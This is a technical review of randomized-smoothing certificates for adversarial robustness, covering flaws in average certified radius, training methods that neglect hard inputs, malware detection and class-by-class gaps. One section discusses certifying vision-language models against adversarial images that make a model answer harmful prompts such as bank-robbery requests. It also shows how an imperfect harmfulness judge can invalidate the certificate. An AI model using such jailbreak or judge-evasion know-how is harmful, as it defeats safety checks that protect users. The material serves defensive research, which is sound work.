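The constant classifier's ACR grows extremely slowly with the number of votes. With ten equally common classes and 100,000 votes, it is 0.38σ, and raising it to 1σ would take roughly 10²⁴ votes per input. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the constant classifier would score 0.19, while ordinary smoothing scores 0.562. The theorem shows that ACR can reward a classifier that is useless on every class but one, not that the leading methods are trivial.

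A smaller example from the same paper, closer to practice, has two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always returns the same label, and the other correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input. The last row below, for the usual number of votes, follows from the same formulas.

| Noisy copies per input | ACR of the constant classifier | ACR of the classifier with p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
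|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The order reverses twice as the number of copies rises from 50 to 200, and beyond that the constant classifier always ranks first. In every row, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 50% for the constant classifier and 100% for the other. An attacker who can choose the input can pick one that the constant classifier already misclassifies, but must overcome a certified radius of at least 0.54 to make the other classifier err.

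The reversals happen because radius rises very unevenly with p_A. At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 corrects only 9 votes in every 1,000 but lifts the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 adds about the same amount and takes 760 corrected votes. This happens because the tails of the bell curve are so thin that the last few votes correspond to a long distance. A small gain in p_A adds about 15 times as much radius at 0.99 as it does just above 0.5, and about 120 times as much at 0.999. Below 0.5 it adds nothing, so a developer who wants a higher ACR has no reason to raise an input's share of correct votes from 10% to 45%.

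Sun and colleagues survey 13 papers. Eight of them both report ACR and claim a new best result, but seven of those eight do not have higher certified accuracy at every radius. Those seven claims therefore depend on gains at some radii outweighing losses at others.

### Training that favours easy inputs

On CIFAR-10, the losses are mostly among weakly certified images. Sun and colleagues compare Gaussian training, the standard method, which adds noise to the training images, with five published alternatives and their own method. At σ = 0.5, all six have a higher ACR than Gaussian training but also more images with a certified radius of zero. The table shows the distributions of radii derived from three of their curves. CAT-RS, a 2023 method that applies different training objectives to easy and hard images, had the highest ACR of the published alternatives.

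| Certified radius | Gaussian training | CAT-RS | Method of Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3% | 37.7% | 40.7% |
| above 0, below 0.5 | 23.0% | 11.8% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 22.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 14.3% | 11.4% | 9.9% |
| 1.5 or more | 9.4% | 27.1% | 29.0% |
| **ACR** | **0.562** | **0.757** | **0.760** |

Compared with Gaussian training, the method of Sun and colleagues raises ACR by 35% but also increases the share of images with a certified radius of zero by almost a third. These extra zeros barely affect the average. Measured as area between the two certified accuracy curves, lower accuracy at small radii subtracts about 0.015 from ACR, while higher accuracy at large radii adds more than 0.2. The median radius rises only slightly, from about 0.41 to about 0.48.

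Which classifier is better against an attacker who selects inputs depends on the claim. At a radius of 0.25, Gaussian training certifies 57.6% of the images and the method of Sun and colleagues certifies 54.8%. At 0.5, Gaussian training certifies 45.7% and the method of Sun and colleagues certifies 49.6%. An attacker who only needs images with a certified radius of zero can use them exclusively with a selection factor of 3.2 against the Gaussian-trained classifier, or 2.5 against the other. The mean certified radius of the weakest 30% of images is zero for both classifiers.

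Sun and colleagues built their method to show that neglecting hard images is enough to win on ACR. It changes Gaussian training in three ways:

- Partway through training, it discards every image whose correct label gets too few votes. At σ = 0.5 the threshold is 40% of the votes, and 80% of the training images remain. At σ = 1 only 58% remain.
- It shows the network the remaining images more often the larger their approximate certified radius is.
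- For images that the network already handles well, it searches for noise of the same overall size that still causes an error, and trains on that noise.

The method's ACR is the highest in the comparison at all three noise levels, although two of the leads are narrow. At σ = 0.25 it scored 0.564 against 0.562 for CAT-RS, but its mean over three repeated runs was 0.561. At σ = 1 the lead is larger, 0.844 against 0.815. On ImageNet its ACR is not the highest, but it achieves between 85% and 97% of the best published methods' improvement over Gaussian training. Deliberately neglecting hard images can therefore raise ACR about as much as years of work on training methods has.

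Most of the increase in test images with a certified radius of zero, however, comes from changes other than discarding images. At σ = 0.5, discarding alone left 31.6% of the test images at zero, about the same as Gaussian training in the main comparison. The search for difficult noise alone left 36.6%. Reweighting and difficult noise together left 43.9%, and adding the discard step to those two lowered the figure to 40.7%. The network may have failed on the discarded images anyway, whereas the extra effort on easy images seems to take capacity from images it could have learned.

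Earlier methods also shift effort towards easy images, to different degrees. As a rough measure of effort, Sun and colleagues compared how strongly easy and hard images influence the network's parameters during training, counting an image as easy if its correct label gets more than half of the votes. The ratio of easy images' influence to hard images' influence is 0.45 under Gaussian training, between 0.78 and 1.00 for three of the published alternatives, and 4.28 for CAT-RS. A method with a ratio of 0.78 has a higher ACR than one with a ratio of 1.00, so the emphasis on easy images cannot fully explain the gains.

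Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition model that has a high ACR but never learns some difficult faces. The banned group described earlier would need only one such face.

They acknowledge that the field has "indeed made progress" at large radii. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 1.5 rose from 9.4% with Gaussian training to 27.1% with CAT-RS. This progress gives real protection when the attacker's input is fixed and happens to be an easy one. In their ImageNet results at σ = 1, the gain comes with no visible sacrifice. CAT-RS and Gaussian training both certify 43.6% of the photographs at radius 0, and CAT-RS certifies more at every other radius they list. A larger block at zero is therefore a common but not a necessary side effect of these methods.

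Papers have continued to report ACR since the critique. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) claims a record ACR of 2.886 at σ = 1 on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Because no certified radius in this setting can exceed about 3.8, a classifier with that ACR could have a radius of zero on up to 24% of the digits. The paper also reports a certified accuracy of 92.0% at radius 1.25, up from 89.8% for the best earlier method. This figure is much more useful, because it means that the classifier that achieved it has a radius of zero on at most 8% of the digits.

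### Publishing the vote shares instead

Sun and colleagues propose two replacements for ACR. When everyone uses the same number of votes and the same confidence level, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels, as some papers already do. This compares training methods fairly because each can use the noise level that suits the radius. But it does not describe any system an attacker would meet, because a system normally runs at one noise level. On CIFAR-10, their own method certifies 76.6% of images at radius 0 with σ = 0.25 and 20.6% at radius 2.0 with σ = 1. A reader of the combined curve could conclude that 23.4% of the images have a radius of zero, but the share is 58.0% for the σ = 1 classifier that produces the result at radius 2.0.

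Their second proposal is to publish the distribution of p_A, the share of votes for the correct label, estimated from a large number of votes such as 100,000. An image that the classifier confidently mislabels has a p_A near 0. From this distribution anyone can compute certified accuracy for another number of votes without running the model again. Suppose a small device can process only 100 noisy copies of each image at σ = 1, and 99% confidence is enough. Certifying a radius of 0.5 then requires a p_A of at least 0.81. In their distribution, 31.6% of the CIFAR-10 images reach that value, and this share is the expected certified accuracy. With 100,000 votes at 99.9% confidence it is 36.5%.

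Comparing models by their distributions is also stricter. One model counts as better than another only if, for every value from 0.5 to 1, at least as many of its inputs as of the other's exceed that value. Many pairs of models then cannot be ranked. At σ = 0.5, the only clear ranking that Sun and colleagues list among the seven methods is CAT-RS above SmoothMix, an earlier method.

For a defender worried about input selection, the most useful part of the distribution is where the correct label gets less than half the votes. Certified-accuracy curves don't distinguish between images in this range. An image whose correct label gets 48% of the votes and one whose correct label gets 2% both have a radius of zero. The classifier may well label the first correctly in use, while the second is almost certainly an error that an attacker can exploit without changing the image.

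### Fewer votes and the weak end

The number of noisy copies that vote on each input affects both ends of a certified-accuracy curve. At the strong end, it sets the largest radius that can be certified, which is about 3.8σ for 100,000 copies, 3.2σ for 10,000 and 1.5σ for 100. In the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5, the method of Sun and colleagues certifies 23.0% of the images at radius 1.75 and none at 2.0. This drop is a result of sampling, which limits the radius to 1.9. It matters little to an attacker looking for weakly certified inputs.

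Using fewer noisy copies of each image turns small certified radii into zeros. It also lowers the average radius, which Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) measured in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the average is 0.501 with 10,000 copies per image, 0.430 with 1,000 and 0.276 with 100. They conclude that developers can save most of the computation with a modest reduction in the average radius. They also derive that with n copies, the average radius is about 1 − 1.64z/√n times its ideal value, where z is 3.29 at the usual confidence. For 1,000 copies, that gives 83% of the ideal value.

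The rule assumes that nearly all inputs have a high p_A, and inputs with a low p_A lose far more of their radius than it suggests. With 1,000 copies, an input with p_A = 0.9 loses about an eighth of its radius, and one with p_A = 0.6 loses about half. With only 100 copies, an input with p_A = 0.6 usually gets a certified radius of zero. A defender who uses fewer copies therefore increases the share of weakly certified inputs by more than the change in the average radius suggests.

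Seferis and colleagues support their assumption with histograms in which most values are close to 1 and few are below 0.5, but Sun and colleagues find that 20% to 50% of CIFAR-10 images have a p_A below 0.5 after training. The average radii are more consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding. If the correct label received at least 80% of the votes on nearly all images, the average radius at σ = 1 would be around 0.8 or higher, but Seferis and colleagues measured 0.513. This mismatch may arise because their histograms show the winning label's share of the votes, whether or not that label is correct.

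### Vision-language models

Smoothing needs a fixed set of labels, but a vision-language model responds to an image and a text prompt in free text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a second language model to classify each answer as harmful or harmless. The method keeps the prompt fixed, adds noise to the image many times, and counts the answers classified as harmless. If a clear majority are harmless, the usual formula gives a radius within which no change to the image can make the majority harmful.

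They tested this on 40 harmful prompts, including requests for instructions on robbing a bank. Earlier researchers had shown that a model that refuses such a prompt may comply when the prompt comes with an adversarially altered image. The vote shares were concentrated near 1 for LLaVA 1.6, an open model, and even closer to 1 for Llama 3.2, which the authors attribute to its stronger safety training. The average radius was similar to that of ordinary image classifiers.

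At least one of the 40 prompts could not be certified for LLaVA because most of the model's answers to it were harmful. The certificate covers only changes to the image, but an attacker normally writes the prompt and so can choose the starting input. One failure is only 2.5% of the list, but an attacker who can try all 40 prompts will find it. The list contains only prompts that earlier researchers happened to write, so it is weak evidence of how many failures exist among all the prompts an attacker could think of.

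The judge can also make mistakes. If it is wrong with probability ε in either direction, and q is the lower bound on the share of answers it calls harmless, the true share is at least (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). When q is above one half, this bound is at least q, so the paper concludes that it is safe to ignore the judge's errors. The argument requires the two kinds of error to be equally likely. Suppose instead that the judge misses 10% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. If it calls 52% of the answers harmless, only about 47% really are, and the certificate would be wrong. Such errors matter most for prompts where only a narrow majority of answers is judged harmless, and an attacker would look for those prompts.

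### Certified malware detection

In malware detection, the attacker clearly chooses the starting input, and the radii are distributed very differently. Huang and colleagues measure a perturbation by the number of bytes an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Their detector deletes most of a file's bytes at random and uses a neural network called MalConv to classify the rest as malicious or benign. It repeats this for many random deletions and takes a majority vote.

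Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes and the detector deletes each byte with probability d. With probability dʳ, all the replaced bytes are deleted, and the network receives the same input it would have received without the attack. The attack can therefore change at most a fraction 1 − dʳ of the votes. If the winning label has a share μ of the votes, it is certified to keep its majority as long as μ − (1 − dʳ) is at least one half. Huang and colleagues show that the same limit holds when the attacker also inserts and deletes bytes.

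Even with a unanimous vote, the certified radius is then at most the largest r for which dʳ is at least one half. The table compares this maximum, calculated from the formula, with the median radii on Sleipnir2, one of the paper's two collections of Windows programs.

| Share of bytes deleted | Highest possible radius (bytes) | Median radius (bytes) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
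| 97% | 22 | 22 | 97.4% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

The median is at or just below the ceiling in every row, so it mainly reflects the deletion rate and gives almost no information about weak files. The median rises fivefold between the last two rows, while the share of misclassified files rises from 3.5% to 16.3%. On the second collection, VTFeed, the median at 99% deletion is again 68 bytes, although accuracy is only 86.9%.

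The paper's certified accuracy is more informative. At 99.5% deletion, 91% of the files are certified at 128 bytes. Since 3.5% are misclassified, only about 5.5% have a correct label and a radius below 128, and nearly all the rest are within ten bytes of the ceiling. The tail is much smaller than for photographs, but an attacker with a selection factor of 11 could still use only files that aren't certified at 128 bytes.

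File size does not appear in the formula, so a large program and a small one with the same vote share get the same radius in bytes, which is a smaller proportion of the large program. The median radius is about 0.06% of the file, and the range is 0 to 9%. A radius of 137 bytes is 0.06% of a file of about 250 kilobytes, while 9% implies a file of at most about 1,500 bytes. Size might also affect the votes, because at 99.5% deletion the network receives about 1,250 bytes of the larger file and 8 of the smaller one, which may not be enough to classify it.

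The medians and the 91% figure pool all malware families, so they don't show whether radii differ between families. A family that makes up 5% of the test files could have no files certified at 128 bytes, and these figures could still be correct. A malware author who noticed this could write programs of that family.

Huang and colleagues offer a defence that takes the attacker's goal into account. Attackers want malicious files to pass as harmless, rarely the reverse, so the detector can flag a file even when only a minority of the votes are for "malicious". This raises the median certified radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy. By the formula, a radius that large requires flagging a file when roughly 5% of the votes are for "malicious". Harmless files can then have a certified radius of at most about 11 bytes, which matters little if nobody wants to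 attack them.

A certificate of a few hundred bytes is meaningful against some attacks. When Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of programs, 83% of the matches involved fewer than 128 bytes. But they note that other attacks make millions of edits, which a certificate of this size does not cover.

### Inputs outside the sample

These curves describe only the inputs that someone certified, which are often few. The usual ImageNet protocol takes every hundredth validation photograph, 500 in total. A certified accuracy near 50% then has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the differences between methods. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least half of them have no photograph in the sample. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certifies 250 photographs, each from a different class,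 so 750 classes are missing.

A small sample also misses rare kinds of input. If a kind of photograph makes up 0.1% of the source, 500 random photographs contain none of it 61% of the time. An attacker with a selection factor of 20 could raise that kind's share only to 2%, which would not change the overall result much. An attacker who can search freely could submit only these photographs. If the sample contained none of them, the published curve would be the same whether they had large radii or none.

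Certifying more test inputs improves estimates of certified radii for kinds of input that are rare in the source. It doesn't help with kinds that are absent from the source, such as malware that nobody has written yet, because computing a program's certified radius requires the file.

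## Class-by-class measurements: who gets the small certificates

Benchmark papers pool all classes in their certified-accuracy curves. An attacker who wants the weakly certified inputs in such a pool has to compute certificates or guess. But an attacker nearly always knows an input's class, because the class is what the picture shows or what the file does. If one class has much smaller certified radii than the others, the attacker only needs to know which class that is, and could learn it from class-by-class results or a few trial submissions.

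Often the attacker's goal already fixes the class, as it does for the malware author. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes the same structure in spam filtering, network-traffic filtering, hate speech removal and fraud detection. In these cases, the defender needs the certified accuracy of the class that attackers use. If any class would suit the attacker, the defender needs the worst-class certified accuracy, which is the lowest certified accuracy of any single class. Neither number can be derived from the overall certified accuracy. For example, the certified accuracy of a class that makes up a tenth of the data could be zero unless the overall figure exceeds 90%.

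### Early measurements

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) mainly studies adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarially perturbed versions of its training images. The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each of its ten classes. An ordinary network mislabelled 11.3% of unperturbed cats and 1.8% of cars. After adversarial training, it mislabelled 34.8% of cats and 6.1% of cars, and under attack it failed on 82.7% of cats and 34.3% of cars. The training made the network more robust on both classes, but far more so on cars. When Xu and colleagues certified a smoothed classifier on the same images, they found the same order, with certified error high for cats and dogs and low for cars and ships.

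They explain the gap with two bell-shaped classes of unequal width. Suppose each input is a single number, class A has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, class B has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the classifier is a single cut-off. The cut-off with the fewest errors is −0.34, which misclassifies 5% of A and 12% of B. If an attacker can move each input by 1, the cut-off with the fewest errors under attack is 0.24. Without an attack, this cut-off misclassifies 1% of A and 19% of B. Minimising the average error under attack therefore lowers the error on the easier class and raises it on the harder one.

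In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) want classifiers for which an attacker with a given perturbation budget gains nothing by targeting one group of inputs over another. They call a departure from this "robustness bias". For each group, they plot the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that lie further than a given distance from the decision boundary. When they use certified radii as the distances, the plot is the group's certified-accuracy curve.

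Their groups include classes, but also race and gender in UTKFace, a collection of face photographs on which they trained networks to predict a person's age group. They stress that predicting age from faces is a dubious task and use it only as an illustration. Measured by certified radii, people aged 40 to 60 and people labelled as black were less robust than the rest in all six networks. Children up to 15 and people labelled as Asian were more robust. The results for ages 15 to 25 and over 60 differed between networks, so which groups are weak does not depend on the data alone.

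Nanda and colleagues score each group by comparing the area under its curve with the area for everyone else. With certified radii, this amounts to comparing ACRs, so a few very large radii can offset many zeros.

They also tested how well certified radii approximate true distances to the decision boundary, using a simple model whose exact distances they could calculate. For 101 of 151 groups from five datasets, the certified radii and the exact distances agreed on whether the group was more or less robust than the rest. Guessing would be right about half the time. Estimates from attacks agreed with the exact distances for 125 groups. One reason for the mismatch is that certified radii apply to the new classifier that smoothing creates. A gap between groups in certified radii therefore describes a system that uses smoothing, and is weak evidence about the network without it.

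### How smoothing shrinks some classes

Smoothing can create gaps between classes even when the base classifier has none. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) traces this to the shape of the region of inputs that the base classifier assigns a particular label.

Suppose the base classifier answers "cat" for every input within a distance of 20 of one typical cat picture, and "other" everywhere else. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the length of the random noise hardly varies from about σ√3072, or 55σ. At σ = 0.5 that length is about 28, so the base classifier answers "other" for nearly every noisy copy of even the typical cat. The smoothed classifier therefore never answers "cat", although no change smaller than 20 alters the base classifier's answer for the typical cat.

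With less noise, the region shrinks without vanishing. The noise is almost at right angles to any given direction, so by Pythagoras, if a picture is at distance a from the centre, a noisy copy of it is about √(a² + dσ²) from the centre, where d is the number of pixel values. "Cat" wins as long as this distance is below the original radius ρ, so the smoothed region's radius is about √(ρ² − dσ²). That is 18.9 at σ = 0.12 and 14.4 at σ = 0.25, and the region disappears at about σ = 0.36. A region with a flat edge doesn't shrink, because noise carries as many copies across the edge in one direction as in the other. The "other" region surrounds the cat region, so it grows as the cat region shrinks.

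Mohapatra and colleagues prove that a ball-shaped region has vanished once σ exceeds ρ√c/√d, where c is the number of classes. This limit is 0.51 for the cat example, though the region actually vanishes at a smaller σ. They also show that narrow regions that extend to infinity, such as cones, lose their tips under smoothing. With only two classes, any region that fits inside a half-space without filling it shrinks when σ is large enough.

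As a class shrinks, its inputs lose their certificates before they are misclassified, because the standard certificate requires a majority of votes and a label can win without one. The class can therefore have a certified radius of zero on all its inputs while the smoothed classifier still labels some of them correctly.

All images with d pixel values between 0 and 1 lie inside a ball of radius √d/2. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore conclude that, for any d, a class whose region lies entirely within that ball has no certificates once the noise level σ reaches about 0.71, which is below the σ = 1 that researchers often use. Real classifiers avoid this outcome because their regions extend well beyond the range of valid images, especially when they have learned to label noisy images.

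The effect is drastic for networks trained without noise. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed one such network, a CIFAR-10 classifier that scored between 78% and 96% on every class before smoothing. At σ = 0.25, accuracy fell to 0% on at least eight of the ten classes, while the best class still had 72%. At σ = 0.5, the best class reached 98%, presumably because the classifier assigned that label to almost every input.

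### Why training with noise need not cure it

Training with Gaussian noise at the level used for voting helps a lot, but the gap between classes remains and widens as the noise level σ grows. The table gives Mohapatra and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained this way, with accuracies measured on unperturbed images.

| σ | Accuracy of the weakest class | Accuracy of the strongest class | ACR |
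|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 |

Between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the ACR barely changes, but the accuracy of the weakest class halves. A developer who compared the two noise levels only by ACR would miss that at σ = 1 nearly four-fifths of the inputs in the weakest class have a radius of zero. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls these gaps a serious fairness problem that researchers must address before smoothing is ready for full practical use.

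Training with noise partly offsets the shrinking because it enlarges the regions of compact classes, which have many examples near their edges. But the two effects need not cancel, and training at high noise levels can overcorrect. Mohapatra and colleagues construct one-dimensional cases in which this happens. In one case that fits their construction, half of all examples belong to class A and sit at position 0. The other half belong to class B, with 40% of all examples at −0.1 and 10% at 0.9. Without noise, a classifier can get every example right.

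With noise of σ = 0.5 added in both training and voting, noisy copies from −0.1 and from 0 are almost impossible to tell apart, and more of them come from A. The best classifier for noisy examples therefore predicts A everywhere between about −0.60 and 0.64. An example at −0.1 then gets 77% of its votes for A, so the smoothed classifier mislabels it and would certify the wrong label. Accuracy is 100% on class A and 20% on class B. Training succeeded at labeling individual noisy copies as accurately as possible, but that doesn't ensure that the majority vote is right for each original example.

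Training on more noisy copies of each image doesn't reliably help. At σ = 0.5, using 10 or 25 copies instead of one raised the weakest class's accuracy from 46% to 51% or 52%, but with 50 copies it fell to 0%. Mohapatra and colleagues recommend limiting σ and fitting the training noise to the shape of the data.

The compact class does worse in the cat example, but the spread-out class does worse here and in Xu and colleagues' explanation. It is therefore hard to tell from the shapes of the classes which will get the small certificates, so a defender has to measure them class by class.

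### A bound and a training penalty for the worst class

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to raise the certified robustness of the worst class directly in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*. They work with the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for another. In the invented three-class example below, each column is a true class, and correct answers count as zero.

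| Predicted label | True cat | True dog | True car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Dog | 40% | 0 | 5% |
| Car | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| **Total error** | **50%** | **25%** | **5%** |

The worst-class error is the largest column total, here 50%. Jin and colleagues bound it using the matrix's largest singular value s, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. In the example s = 0.415. Their theorem has the form

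worst-class error ≤ μs + (a complexity term),

where s comes from the confusion matrix on the training images and the inequality holds with high probability for new images. The factor μ is at most the square root of the number of classes. The complexity term falls as the smallest class gets more training examples, and rises with the depth, width and weights of the network.

They call s the largest eigenvalue, but their proof and algorithm use the largest singular value, and the difference matters. If a two-class classifier is always right about the first class and wrong about half of the second, the largest eigenvalue of its confusion matrix is 0, while the largest singular value is 0.5, the true worst-class error.

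Jin and colleagues found that μ was close to 1 in 10,000 simulations for each of several matrix sizes. But they generated the matrices at random, and the column totals of a large random matrix tend to be similar. The case that matters here is a single class that is much worse than the rest. If one of ten classes has an error of 50%, spread evenly over the other nine labels, and the other classes have no errors, then s is only 0.17 and μ has to be 3.

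The theorem gives little reassurance about any real classifier. Its complexity term includes the square of the number of layers and the square of the largest input length. For a network with 110 layers, like the one in the paper's experiments, this term far exceeds 1 unless the weights are very small, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. The proof also assumes that the smoothing noise usually changes the network's scores by only a small fraction of a chosen margin. Even a tight version would bound only the smoothed classifier's error on unperturbed inputs, not the share of a class that lacks a certificate at radius 0.5 or 1.0.

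The theorem is more useful as a motivation for the training penalty. Before each pass through the training images, the program computes the confusion matrix and how much s would rise if each entry rose slightly. It then adds an extra loss for each misclassified image, in proportion to that sensitivity. Error counts change in whole-number jumps and so have no useful gradient for training, so the extra loss uses a smooth measure of how far the network's output is from the correct label.

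In the three-class example, the weight is 0.96 for cats labelled as dogs, 0.24 for cats labelled as cars and 0.11 for cars labelled as dogs. The weight is below 0.001 for dogs labelled as cats, although this is a common error. The penalty falls almost entirely on the worst class and its most frequent confusion. If another class becomes the worst, the weights shift to it at the next pass.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned existing CIFAR-10 classifiers with this penalty for ten passes. The table gives overall certified accuracy at three radii, then worst-class certified accuracy.

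| Classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25, Gaussian training | 60.0% / 32% | 42.8% / 20% | 0% / 0% |
| σ = 0.25, with penalty | 60.0% / 42% | 43.8% / 24% | 0% / 0% |
| σ = 0.5, Gaussian training | 54.6% / 26% | 41.4% / 14% | 23.4% / 2% |
| σ = 0.5, with penalty | 54.6% / 34% | 41.2% / 20% | 23.6% / 4% |
| σ = 0.5, adversarial training | 54.0% / 24% | 45.4% / 12% | 31.0% / 2% |

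At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, Gaussian training certifies 23.4% of all images but only 2% of the worst class. For an attacker who knows only which class is worst, 98% of that class's images have no certificate at that radius. At radius 0.5, the penalty raises the worst class's certified share from 14% to 20% and barely changes the overall figure.

Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.25 without the penalty also raises the worst class's figure at radius 0.5 from 14% to 20%. The overall figure rises only from 41.4% to 42.8%, so a developer comparing overall figures might see little reason to prefer the lower noise level. The worst class's gain fits the account of Mohapatra and colleagues, in which more noise hurts some classes much more than others. A defender who needs a radius of only 0.5 can therefore improve the worst class as much by lowering σ as by adding the penalty at the higher σ, and doing both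 raises it to 24%.

Adversarial training raises the overall figure at radius 1.0 from 23.4% to 31.0% but leaves the worst class at 2%, so the improvement makes no difference to an attacker restricted to that class.

### Fifty images per class

These worst-class figures come from only 50 test images per class, so each image counts for two percentage points. The rise from 14% to 20% means the classifier certified ten images instead of seven, and the rise from 2% to 4% means two instead of one. A 95% confidence interval for seven out of 50 runs from about 6% to 27%. Both classifiers used the same test images, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than two separate samples would. But even if the penalty gained three images of one class and lost none, three changes that were equally likely to be gains or losses would all be gains one time in eight.

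Jin and colleagues also tested four earlier methods for evening out classes, all with the same ten passes of fine-tuning. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, these reached 16% or 18% in the worst class. The new penalty beat them by one or two images.

The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. The worst-class figure is higher than with Gaussian training in all nine combinations of noise level and radius where any images are certified, but the nine results are not independent because they use the same test images and several come from the same classifier.

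Picking the minimum of ten noisy estimates also biases the result downward, because the class with the lowest score probably had bad luck with its images. If all ten classes had a true certified accuracy of 41.4%, samples of 50 images would give an average minimum of about 31%, so a result of 41% overall and 31% in the worst class would not be evidence of a real difference between classes. The measured minimum was 14%, which would occur less than once in a thousand times if all classes were equal. At radius 1.0, the minimum of 2% is just as unlikely. The disparity is therefore real, but its size is uncertain and probably somewhat smaller than measured.

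The bias disappears if a tester identifies the weak class on one set of images and measures it on another. Using all 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images in a class would reduce the uncertainty to about 2.5 percentage points either way at a certified accuracy of 20%. Computing time is a much bigger obstacle for ImageNet. Certifying 50 photographs in each of 1,000 classes takes about 64 days on one graphics card at the 110 seconds per photograph that Park and colleagues cite.

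Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so to save computation, Jin and colleagues found the original classifier's worst class and certified 50 images of it before and after fine-tuning. At a radius of 0.05, that class's certified accuracy rose from 12% to 18%. Another class may have become the worst after fine-tuning, and this procedure would not detect it.

### Certificates for the mistakes that matter

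When attackers want one particular mistake, a defender can do better than treating all classes alike. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, let the defender state the cost of mistaking each class for each other class. They then certify only against mistakes that have a cost. If p_H is the largest share of the votes for any harmful label, the radius is

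(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_H)).

Suppose σ = 0.5 and a classifier of skin photographs gives 60% of its votes to melanoma, 35% to another cancer and 5% to a harmless mole. Ignoring the small allowance for sampling, the standard radius is 0.13, but it rises to 0.47 if the only mistake that matters is calling a cancer harmless. Some inputs can therefore leave the weakly certified tail without any change to the classifier, because the standard certificate also rules out confusing one cancer with another, a mistake no attacker wants.

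Xin and colleagues also train classifiers to have larger radii for the costly mistakes, and report that this largely preserves overall accuracy. They again summarize the results with an average, the mean cost over test inputs from classes where some mistakes are costly. An attacker who can choose among malignant images would still look for the ones with the smallest radii.

Pfrommer and colleagues consider problems with two classes, only one of which needs protection. Their network scores each input and labels it malicious if the score is above zero. The score is a convex function of certain features of the input, so its graph never falls below any of its tangent planes. To certify a file, the program calculates how far an attacker would have to move it for the tangent plane to reach zero. Within that distance, the network still labels the file malicious, because the true score is at least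 as high as the plane. The certificate takes a single calculation instead of thousands of votes and holds with certainty, but it works only for the malicious class.

Adding a constant to all scores enlarges every malicious file's radius but causes more false alarms, as lowering the flagging threshold did for Huang and colleagues. Pfrommer and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, the classifier calls everything malicious. Certified accuracy for one class therefore means little without the accuracy of the other. To compare methods fairly, Pfrommer and colleagues choose the constant that makes the two classes equally accurate on unperturbed inputs. Few real systems would use that balance, since a mail filter that deleted legitimate messages as often as it let spam through would be useless.

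### What equalising the classes achieves

Suppose two equally common classes have certified accuracies of 99% and 91%, and a new training method brings both to 95%. The average is unchanged, but whether the system is now safer depends on which inputs the attacker can choose.

An attacker who can pick the class but cannot tell inputs within it apart finds an uncertified input 9% of the time before the classes' certified rates are equalised and 5% of the time afterwards. If the attacker can also make uncertified inputs ten times more common within the class, equalising reduces the uncertified share from 90% to 50%. An attacker who can inspect 100 independent candidates from the class has a more than 99% chance of finding an uncertified one both before and after equalising. If the attacker's goal ties them to the class that was 99% certified, equalising raises their chance from 1% to 5%. Spammers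 are tied to the spam class in this way, so a spam filter's developer should want that class to be better protected than legitimate mail.

At the levels Jin and colleagues report, equalising matters even less to an attacker who can compute certificates. Raising the worst class from 14% to 20% certified leaves 80% of its images uncertified, and the attacker needs a selection factor of just 1.25 within the class to use only those images. Many of them may withstand an actual attack, but the certificates don't guarantee it.

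How much average accuracy is lost by improving the weak classes depends on the method. Xu and colleagues found that simply giving the weak classes more weight in adversarial training raised the average error on unperturbed images from 15.5% to 19.2%, while the worst class's error under attack fell only from 82.7% to 80.1%. Their own method adjusts these weights during training and also trains weak classes against larger perturbations. One version cut the worst class's error under attack to 69.5%, with an average error on unperturbed images of 17.0%. A variant of this method gained much less in the certified setting. When Jin and colleagues tested it at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, the worst class's certified accuracy rose from 14% to 16%, a difference of one image, and overall certified accuracy did not change.

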